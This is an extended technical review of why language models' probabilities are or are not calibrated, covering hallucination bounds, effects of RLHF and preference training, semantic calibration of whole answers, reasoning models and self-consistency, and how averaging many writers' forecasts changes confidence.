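Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion about calibration by a shorter route, and then show that it comes at a price. They treat a model as a set of probabilities over whole texts. Let $A$ be the texts to which the model gives more than some small threshold probability. The calibration gap is

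$$\delta=\lvert\hat p(A)-p(A)\rvert,$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $A$ and $p(A)$ is the share of real text that does.

Suppose these shares are 60% and 50%. Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

$$-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)\bigr).$$

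At $s=1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$, or 0.1 in the example. Because the slope is positive, a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss, and at $s=2/3$ the two shares are equal. If a model is flexible enough to make this one adjustment, training should leave it with a gap close to zero. A small gap is a weak guarantee, because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would also have a small gap.

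Kalai and colleagues then assume that the training text contains no false statements. Real text contains many, but these would only add to the model's errors, so the assumption makes their conclusion harder to reach. They show that a calibrated model has to say false things even if its training text is entirely true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example because no pattern connects a person with a date. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can do no better than give each day a probability of about 1/365, so whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Its probabilities are accurate, but the sentence it writes looks just as confident as one giving a birthday it knows, such as Einstein's. The paper reports that the chat model DeepSeek-V3, when asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different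 wrong dates in three attempts.

The rate of such errors depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. This follows from an estimator due to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have turned up only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be something entirely new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. With $N$ training examples, the bound for birthdays is

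$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\text{share seen once}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For 100 million examples, a share of 20% and no calibration gap, the error rate is at least 18%. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The bound subtracts the calibration gap, so a model can make fewer errors by being miscalibrated. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never give a wrong birthday, but it would predict text very poorly.

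Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". One of their examples is a claim about who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, where, and why. If half of such claims appear only once in the training text, about half of those that a calibrated model produces will be false. They point out that calibration doesn't require a model to make errors about the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times, or in arithmetic, which follows rules.

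Their definition of calibration applies to pieces of information instead of tokens, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration on tokens alone can be nearly worthless. For example, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is naturally calibrated on tokens but writes mostly gibberish.

### The text and the truth

Log loss calibrates a model only to the text, so a model that predicts well will repeat a myth about as often as writers do. This happens on TruthfulQA, a test built around false answers that sound right, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, and that it improved greatly after post-training. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated on the same test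 when the prompt listed the options with letters. The training loss alone can't explain that result, so there must be other reasons why probabilities that match the text often match the truth. The likely ones are that the errors of many writers partly cancel out and that the prompt affects which kind of text the model continues.

Even the match with the text is open to dispute. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 2,687 openings from 55 English passages. About 40 people had suggested the next word for each opening, and the paper compared the spread of their suggestions with the spread of words that a model produced. It measured the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

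GPT-2's predictions were 0.64 away from people's on average, while the predictions of two groups of people from the same pool were 0.42 apart. For BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, the average distance from people was 0.61. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on some of the passages didn't help. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's predictions with human ones to make it look as human as a second group of people. GPT-2 did worst where many different words would have fitted. The researchers suspect this is because the same context rarely appears twice in a model's training data, so the model is trained on one continuation where people could have written dozens.

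However, GPT-2 had a calibration error of 2 points when measured against the word that came next in the passage. The people's suggestions, treated as a forecast, had an error of 14 points. Ilia and Aziz conclude that calibration error is an unreliable measure in this setting, because it ranks a small model above humans at a task about human language.

A less drastic reading also fits the numbers, which is that the two measures measure different things. Suppose a certain word follows 90% of the time in half of all contexts and 50% in the other half, and a model always gives it 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it is 20 points off in every context. The study is good evidence that these models' probabilities don't accurately reflect how often people would write each word in a particular context. It doesn't refute the claim that the models are calibrated to the text, and GPT-2's error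 of 2 points supports that claim. The suggestions are also an imperfect stand-in for writing, because guessing a stranger's next word is different from writing your own. And the base models in the study are old, so newer ones may match human variety better.

### What happens when the loss changes

Ilia and Aziz also tested ChatGPT, which had been through post-training. It was further from people than either base model, at 0.76, and its calibration error against the original text was 45 points when they sampled its answers one at a time. This agrees with the explanation from log loss, because if log loss produces calibration, training a model on something else should make its calibration worse.

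The best-known evidence comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.7 points before post-training and 7.4 points after. These figures count all four options of each question, so the errors for the chosen option alone are probably larger. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used, the model was about equally accurate on average before and after post-training, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its accuracy.

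A reward for correct answers can have this effect because it is not a proper score. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that answers like the first one are right 70% of the time. The model gives the first answer with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q.$$

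A model that keeps its probability at 70% earns 0.58 points on average, and one that always gives the first answer earns 0.70. The reward keeps rising until $q$ reaches 100%, where the log loss would be infinite. A wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, so the reward does not penalize overconfidence.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of them grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose 9 points for a wrong answer, gain 1 for a correct one, and get 0 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains $p-9(1-p)$ on average by answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above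 90%. This rule would reward a model for abstaining when $p$ is below the threshold. It still wouldn't be a proper score for answer probabilities, because above the threshold a model again does best by always giving its most likely answer.

The damage from such training can be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues applied RLHF to their own base models, and the resulting models looked very badly calibrated. They then increased the temperature from 1 to 2.5, which raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, 90% becomes 71% and 99% becomes 86%, while the order of the options stays the same. This one change largely repaired calibration on three tests. It is close to the kind of simple edit that Błasiok and colleagues had in mind, which would gain little after training on log loss but gained a lot after RLHF. Kadavath and colleagues warn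 that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the problem to what they call preference collapse. When a model trains on pairs of answers, it tends to favour the preferred one more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the model may give it nearly all the probability. They argue that this carries over to exam questions, where the model puts almost all the probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They tested one model trained with RLHF (Vicuna) and three trained with direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate scoring model. The errors below are in percentage points and are calculated only for the option the model chose.

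| Model | After preference training | With a fitted temperature | After fine-tuning on correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral (7B) | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The fine-tuning in the last column used log loss again. The researchers trained each model on 3,000 exam questions to predict the letter of the correct answer. The target was now an answer key rather than what people had written, so training with log loss pushed the models directly towards calibration to the truth. On a science test that the models hadn't trained on, calibration errors fell from 9–13 points to 2–7, and accuracy rose slightly.

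Training with log loss did not produce good calibration in every version of the experiment. When the researchers also trained on the wording of the questions, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. They see this as a trade-off that begins once accuracy passes a certain threshold. The cause could also be the problem that affected the old image classifiers, since the models went through the same 3,000 questions five times.

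Xiao and colleagues chose the four models for their poor calibration, so they are not a fair sample. The official Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used a version that other researchers had post-trained. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 10.8 points for a post-trained Llama 3.1 of the same size, 16.7 for a Qwen2.5 model and 23.8 for a Gemma 3 model.

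They reduced these errors to 2.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points with one temperature per model, which they found without an answer key. They chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model closest to its base model, both in the confidence of its answers and in how steadily its prediction formed from one layer of the network to the next. Matching the base model reduced the errors, which is further evidence that base models are well calibrated.

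Luo and colleagues also compared the two versions layer by layer. When both versions chose the same answer, their internal predictions were nearly the same throughout, and post-training only inflated the final confidence, as in Anthropic's experiment. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged abruptly at some middle layer. Copying the base model's confidence would make little sense in these cases, because that confidence belongs to a different answer.

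Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. In the test on sorting users' requests, three of eight post-trained models were better calibrated than their base versions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) found mixed results among reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Some developers first train such a model to imitate examples of reasoning and then reward it for correct answers that a program can check. Others use only the rewards or only the imitation.

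In models with only one of these stages, the probability of an answer no longer matched its chance of being right. Yao and colleagues found that some of the information about uncertainty had also disappeared from these models' internal states, whereas it had become easier to detect in models with both stages. Accuracy on trivia followed the same pattern. MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, dropped from 45% to 16% after training on rewards alone, while DeepSeek-R1, which had both stages, scored 79% compared with 77% for the related model without long reasoning. The comparison is rough because the models come from different developers and the exact starting point wasn't available for some of them.

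The result for models trained only by imitation seems to conflict with the explanation from log loss, since imitation also uses log loss. But the training text is different. Developers usually collect the examples to imitate from a stronger model and select them for quality, so a weaker model learns to continue solutions that it often couldn't have found itself. Yao and colleagues don't test this, but the result is what we would expect if log loss fits a model's probabilities to its training text, because the solutions in that text succeed far more often than the model's own.

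## From single tokens to whole answers

Log loss explains why a base model's probabilities for the next token are calibrated. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, because the whole answer is a single letter. Most other answers take several tokens, and a model can word the same answer in many ways.

Suppose a base model gives these probabilities to complete answers to the question "What is the capital of France?":

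| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.40 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.15 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 0.20 | Lyon |

The most likely string has a probability of 0.40, but 80% of the model's answers mean Paris, so its semantic confidence is 0.80. If the model is right on 80% of the questions where it splits its probability like this, its semantic confidence is calibrated, but the probability of the top string makes it look 40 points underconfident. A prompt that asked for full sentences would spread the answers over more strings and lower the probability of the top one, though the model's confidence in Paris would be no lower.

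Calibrated tokens don't guarantee that the 0.80 is right. Token calibration is an average over every token in a text, and only a few of them determine what an answer means. If one token in fifty does, and the model is overconfident by 20 points on those tokens alone, the average gap over all tokens is 0.4 points.

Researchers also usually measure token calibration on existing text, where each prediction follows a passage that a person wrote. When a model writes an answer, every token after the first follows tokens the model produced. If one of them is slightly odd, the model continues from text unlike its training data, and the next token may be odder.

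### Growing uncertainty in long texts

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift in 19 base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They call a model entropy calibrated if its average uncertainty about its own writing equals its average log loss on human writing:

$$\mathbb E_{\hat Y\sim\hat p}\bigl[-\ln\hat p(\hat Y)\bigr]=\mathbb E_{Y\sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln\hat p(Y)\bigr]$$

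Here $\hat p$ is the model, $\hat Y$ is a text it writes, and $Y$ is a text drawn from the distribution of human writing, $p^*$. The earlier comparison of entropy and loss in OLMo 2 and Pythia measured both on existing text.

Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. On the human continuations, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. In the models' own continuations, the entropy per token kept rising. Entropy higher than the log loss is a kind of underconfidence, and it goes along with incoherent text. A model with too little entropy tends to repeat itself.

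Braverman and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2020, showed that even a very good model can drift as it generates more text. If $\varepsilon$ is the model's divergence from human text, meaning its log loss minus the lowest possible log loss, the gap at step $t$ can be as large as $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}$.

On the Wikipedia passages and stories, large models drifted nearly as much as small ones. Cao and colleagues explain this with a toy model that goes off the rails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token occurs in proportion to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training examples $m$ as

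$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

For the two kinds of prose, $\alpha$ is about 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. The researchers plotted the calibration error of the newer model families against model size and found exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. Reducing the error to a tenth takes ten billion times as much data at an exponent of −0.1, and a thousand times as much at −1/3. The match with the toy model is encouraging, but it is based on three collections of text.

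Post-training and lowering the temperature both reduced the entropy, but they also raised the log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can, in principle, be reduced without raising the log loss. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it. The procedure is far too slow to use, and it relies on the assumption that a program can learn to predict that future uncertainty.

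Entropy calibration has little to do with whether a text is true, since a story can continue in many ways, none of them wrong. A one-sentence answer is also too short to drift much. To check whether the 80% for Paris is right, we need a definition of calibration that applies to meanings.

### Calibration for groups of answers

Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple gave such a definition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, along with an explanation of why base models often meet it. They start with a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and a written answer $z$ and returns a group. If $B$ groups answers by meaning, it puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" together. The probability of a group is the total probability of the strings in it:

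$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

Let $k^*$ be the group with the highest probability. The model's confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$, which is 0.80 in the example. The model is calibrated for these groups if, among all questions on which its confidence is $c$, the top group contains the correct answer $y$ in a share $c$ of cases:

$$\Pr\bigl[B(x,y)=k^*\;\big|\;\pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr]=c$$

The definition covers only the model's top answer. A stricter one would require all the groups' probabilities to be right at once, but with thousands of possible answers, researchers couldn't estimate whether a model met it.

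### Why log loss should calibrate meanings

The explanation for whole answers extends the argument that a model is calibrated when no simple edit of its forecasts would lower its loss. Here, the edit has to change the probabilities of many strings at once.

Suppose that on questions where the model's semantic confidence is 80%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. An editor could multiply the probability of every string in the top group by 0.375 and rescale all the strings so that they again add up to 1. "Paris", "It's Paris" and the full sentence would then have 0.30, 0.19 and 0.11, which makes 0.60 together, and "Lyon" would have 0.40. The three wordings keep their proportions, but the confidence now matches the accuracy. The average log loss on these questions changes by

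$$-0.6\ln 0.375+\ln(0.8\times 0.375+0.2)\approx-0.10,$$

so the model was paying about 0.10 nats per question for its overconfidence.

The Apple researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for a set of groups exactly when no edit of this kind, with a multiplier that depends only on the model's confidence, can lower its average log loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which the squared calibration error is at most half the reduction in average log loss from the best such edit. In the example, the squared error is 0.04 and half the reduction is 0.05.

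The theorem holds for any grouping of answers, even by length or first letter, so it can't be used to predict which groupings a real model will be calibrated for. The next step is to assume informally, as for single predictions, that training has already taught a base model any loss-lowering edit it could easily learn. The researchers cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others as partial support. Roughly, if small networks can carry out a set of edits, then after minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks, those edits can't lower it further. No one has proved the assumption for language models trained in the usual way.

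It remains to say when an edit is easy to learn. The difficulty is that the edit applies to whole answers, but the model produces one token at a time. To make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the very first token, and for that it needs to know where each possible first token is likely to lead. Let $g_i$ be the probability that an answer beginning with the tokens up to $z_i$ will end up in the top group, and let $s$ be the multiplier. The edited probability of the next token is then

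$$\tilde p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\;\propto\;p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(s-1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

With $s=0.375$, a first token that always leads to Paris gets a factor of 0.375, and one that never does gets 1. If answers that begin with "The" lead to Paris three times out of four, "The" gets a factor of 0.53. The multiplier depends on the model's overall confidence, so the model must also compute that confidence before it writes anything.

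The researchers prove that a small circuit can carry out the edit if it receives the original token probabilities and these forecasts. The edit is therefore easy to represent, but they again only conjecture that training will find it.

Together, the steps suggest that a base model's semantic confidence will be calibrated if the model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. This condition doesn't depend on which meaning is correct, so a researcher can test it without an answer key.

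Like the argument for single tokens, this one explains only calibration to the text. It also requires the questions to resemble the training text.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

The Apple researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open questions: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions. For each question, they gave the model five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1.

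The solved examples came in three styles, so that the model would answer with a word or phrase, with a full sentence, or with its reasoning followed by an answer. The last style, chain of thought, was used only for mathematics. A second language model reduced each full-sentence answer to a short one. For the factual questions, that model also judged whether two short answers meant the same thing, as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" do.

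| Model | Style of answer | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Word or phrase | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Full sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on the harder mathematics |

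The results for full sentences are particularly good evidence for the theory. The researchers varied the wording of the example sentences, so the models had many ways to phrase each answer, and the probability of any one string was a poor measure of confidence in the answer. The models were still well calibrated, as we would expect if calibration depends on meanings.

The findings on post-trained models agree with the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which post-training accounted for most of the extra calibration error and the chat format for only 2.7 points. To see which kind of post-training worsens calibration, the Apple researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization. The version trained with direct preference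 optimization was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better.

The Mistral comparison fits the log-loss explanation, since the first two versions were trained with log loss and the preference stage did not use it. It also supports the paper's earlier claim about post-training better than its later, broader one. The November 2025 abstract named reinforcement learning as the cause, but the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* named "instruction-tuning procedures", a term that usually includes training on example conversations.

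#### Size and accuracy

Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as large ones. Because developers often don't publish how they trained their models, the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered without reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options. Both results can be true because choosing a letter requires the model to handle the format as well as the question, and small models may be worse at handling the format.

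An overconfident model's accuracy limits how large its calibration error can be. A model that gives every answer 100% and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 20 points, and no overconfident model with the same accuracy can have a larger one. More accurate post-trained models can therefore look better calibrated without being any better at judging their own answers. Apart from this limit, the researchers saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models.

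#### Whether a model can foresee its answers

To test the foresight condition directly, the researchers used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question from a base model, kept only the final answers, and trained the LoRA version to produce those answers straight from the question. If the base model normally reasoned first, the LoRA version had to predict the answer that reasoning would have reached without writing it out.

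The researchers tested the LoRA version on 2,000 questions held back from training. Its score was the divergence between the base model's distribution of answers and the distribution it predicted, which equals its log loss minus the entropy of the base model's answers. A perfect prediction scores 0. They ran the test on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles, which gave 15 results.

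Models whose answers were easy to predict also had low calibration errors. Most of the results with hard-to-predict answers and high calibration errors came from chain of thought, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering immediately. The smallest model strengthens the case for a link, because it was also hard to predict and poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without reasoning. Still, 15 results from one model family on one set of questions are modest support for a general theory.

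The researchers acknowledge several limits. They studied only confidence measured by sampling, and other kinds, such as confidence stated in words, might behave differently. Sampling 50 answers to each question takes a lot of compute, so the method isn't always practical. Four sets of questions can't represent every subject, and some steps of the theory still lack precise definitions and proofs.

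### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

A base model that must answer a mathematics problem immediately puts its probability directly on the possible numbers. If it tends to be overconfident, training can correct this from the first token. When the model reasons first, it usually can't predict its answer until it has done the steps. To raise the probability of the right answer, it would have to favour, from the first word, the lines of reasoning that lead there, and a model that could already do that would have little need to reason.

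This explains why chain of thought could break calibration, but not why the model ends up underconfident. That happens because the researchers measure accuracy by checking only whether the most common answer is right, however small its share of the samples.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 5% chance of a slip at each one. The chance of no slips is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so about 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer. If the slips lead to different wrong answers, the other 20 samples are scattered, and the right answer is easily the most common. On problems like this, the semantic confidence is about 60%, but the most common answer is correct almost 100% of the time.

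On GSM8K, the base models behaved much like this. Their most common answer was almost always correct, but it led the other answers by only a small margin. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured may contribute, since it is also excess uncertainty that builds up over a long text, but they didn't check whether answers were correct.

By the same arithmetic, reasoning would lead to overconfidence if most samples made the same mistake, because they would agree on a wrong answer and their agreement would look like knowledge. A model's calibration after reasoning therefore depends both on how often it makes mistakes and on whether those mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

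### Later studies of agreement

The largest follow-up so far seems to contradict the result on chain of thought. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly in science and arithmetic. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared four measures of confidence in whole responses, and only agreement between samples was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, were nearly always high, whether or not the answer was right.

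The study doesn't directly test the Apple theory, because the part on whole responses left out base models. Müller and colleagues judged that base models didn't understand the long tasks well enough. The theory gives no reason to expect post-trained models to be calibrated, but it doesn't rule it out.

The two groups also measured different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues presented each of the four options separately and had the model reason ten times about whether it was correct. A model gets credit for rejecting wrong options, so one that firmly accepts a wrong option and rejects the other three, including the right one, has still judged two of the four correctly. This makes high agreement look more reliable than it would if the model had to pick one answer.

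Müller and colleagues also summarized calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A straight line well above or below the diagonal would have a perfect correlation and still be badly calibrated. However, they report that the curves were well aligned, and the arithmetic questions don't have the problem with options because models gave their own numbers. The study is good evidence that agreement can remain informative through long reasoning, but weaker evidence that agreement equals accuracy at each level.

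Müller and colleagues also looked at the probability of the final answer letter after a model had reasoned. In two families of reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral, nearly all the probability was on one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options as they reasoned, and their letter probabilities were at least as well calibrated as those of base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but those methods aren't public and the study couldn't test this.

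*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports less favourable results for agreement. In twelve comparisons, the correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer was always positive but never above 0.6. We can learn little about calibration from this figure, because Ann, the perfectly calibrated weather forecaster from the beginning, also has a correlation of exactly 0.6 between her forecasts and the weather.

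The error rates are a more serious problem. On GPQA, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a smaller "nano" model. Both models were overconfident by roughly 30 points or more on these questions. The way Müller and colleagues counted options could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because a model that always picks one option and is right on 52% of questions judges 76% of the options correctly.

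These errors can only arise if samples make the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines whether reasoning makes that more common. It compares a model at two sizes with and without a chain of reasoning, keeping the prompt and sampling settings the same, and uses 74,944 samples from five benchmarks to measure the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The paper concludes that reasoning concentrates errors, which would make agreement a worse sign that an answer is right. Scattered errors, by contrast, would explain the base models' underconfidence.

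If errors concentrate, majority voting should also help less. Going from one sample to eight improved accuracy three times as much without reasoning as with it, but the researchers didn't rely on this comparison. The measure they used instead gave a result in the expected direction (p = 0.10), which they describe as supporting the effect but not confirming it.

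## Averaging over many writers

The answers in a training text come from many people. If those people make different mistakes, a model that matches the text can be better calibrated than they are. If many of them make the same mistake, the model is likely to repeat it with high confidence.

A base model that can't tell who wrote a passage predicts a mixture of what the possible writers would put next. Its confidence in an answer is the share of those writers who would give it, so the model can be unsure even if every writer is certain.

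### Ten certain writers

Suppose ten people answer a long list of two-option questions, always with complete certainty. On the questions where they split seven to three, a model that imitates them but can't tell which of them is answering gives the majority answer a probability of 70%.

Suppose also that the majority is right on 70% of these questions. A certain writer gets a Brier score of 0 when right and 1 when wrong. The ten writers average 0.3 when the majority is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, so their mean score is

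$$0.7\times 0.3+0.3\times 0.7=0.42.$$

The model misses by 0.3 when the majority is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong, and scores

$$0.7\times 0.3^2+0.3\times 0.7^2=0.21.$$

The gain of 0.21 equals the amount of disagreement among the writers. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are forecasts of the same event, $\bar r$ is their average and $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), then

$$\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-y)^2=(\bar r-y)^2+\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

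The left side is the writers' mean score, and the first term on the right is the score of the average forecast. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.21 for a seven-to-three split. This variance doesn't depend on the outcome, so the gain from averaging is the same however often the majority is right.

| Majority is right on | Writers' mean Brier score | Mixture's Brier score | Gain | Mixture's confidence minus its accuracy |
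| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of questions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.21 | −25 points |
| 70% of questions | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 40% of questions | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | +30 points |

The mixture is underconfident in the first row, calibrated in the middle row, and overconfident in the last. It does better than the average writer in all three. In the last row, the writers are right 46% of the time but always 100% sure, so they are overconfident by 54 points. The mixture is less overconfident than that.

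*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* describes a similar principle for estimates of quantities. If two judges' estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth, the average of their estimates must be more accurate overall than the average judge. In its experiments, many people thought averaging would only match the average judge's accuracy.

Two probability forecasts can't fall on opposite sides of the truth, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the ten writers would average 0.42, the same as the mixture. Averaging helps because the Brier score squares the distance, so it penalizes one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. Log loss penalizes writers who are certain and wrong even more heavily.

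The model averages the answers people write down rather than the beliefs behind them, so averaging lowers its confidence only where those answers differ. If ten writers each think it 55% likely that absinthe is a liqueur, all ten write "liqueur", and the model gives that answer a probability of nearly 100%, which makes it far more confident than any of them.

### When vote shares match accuracy

The mixture is calibrated only if the majority's share of the vote matches how often the majority is right. With two options, for every seven questions on which 70% of writers are right, there must be three on which 70% are wrong.

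Averaging does nothing to make the majority's vote share match how often the majority is right. If a thousand writers answered independently and each had a 70% chance of being right, the vote would split about 70 to 30 on every question, but the majority would almost never be wrong, so the mixture would be underconfident by 30 points. If most of the writers had copied their answer from the same unreliable book, the majority could easily be wrong more often than its vote share implies. Trick questions would have the same effect.

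On many questions the vote share hardly matters, because almost everyone who writes about the subject gets it right. If the text gives the correct answer to 97% of the questions on a test, the model's calibration error against the truth can be at most 3 percentage points higher than its error against the text, because the two differ on only 3% of the questions. Many textbook facts are probably like this. When a model is 70% sure of such a fact, the missing 30% comes from its own poor grasp of the text, not necessarily from any disagreement among writers. Such facts may account for a good part of the calibration that researchers find on exam questions.

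The example of ten writers is also idealized, because no crowd has written answers to most exact questions, so the model has to generalize from similar passages. Ilia and Aziz's study of next-word suggestions showed that, at least in older models, the resulting probabilities can be far from the shares of a real group of people who would suggest each word.

### Averaged forecasts from people

Psychologists have tested how averaging affects human confidence. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two situations. In one, people draw on different knowledge, so their errors are largely independent. In the other, they have the same information and differ only through random slips in turning it into a number.

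The theory they tested comes from a 1997 paper by Thomas Wallsten and others. If people's knowledge is independent, the average probability they give to true statements settles at some value above 50% as the group grows, and the average for false statements settles equally far below 50%. The value for true statements may be only 65%. But once random errors have averaged out, any average above 50% almost certainly belongs to a true statement, so the average is very informative but very underconfident. If everyone has the same information, averaging removes the random errors but leaves any bias they share.

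To test the first situation, Ariely and colleagues reanalysed answers that Peter Juslin and Anders Winman had collected from 60 students in Uppsala. The 120 questions were about pairs of countries that the experimenters had drawn at random, such as which of the two had the larger population. If a student was 70% sure of one option, Ariely and colleagues treated this as a probability of 70% for that statement and 30% for its opposite. The table shows average results for groups of different sizes, including the two parts of Murphy's formula that vary.

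| Students averaged | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.009 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 0.148 | 0.034 | 0.136 |
| 20 | 0.144 | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| 60 | 0.142 | 0.056 | 0.164 |

Averaging improved the forecasts but made their calibration worse. Single students were already fairly well calibrated, with a miscalibration term of 0.009, and averaging raised it to 0.056. The term squares the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so the typical gap grew from about 9 points to about 24, with the averaged forecasts underconfident. Among statements given a probability above 50%, 82% were true with one student, 90% with six, and almost 95% with all 60.

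The published statistics imply that groups of every size gave true statements an average estimate of about 65% and false ones about 35%. In larger groups, the estimates clustered more closely around these two averages, until those for true and false statements hardly overlapped. This happened even though the students' errors lacked the independence that the theory requires. The correlation between two students' estimates averaged 0.40.

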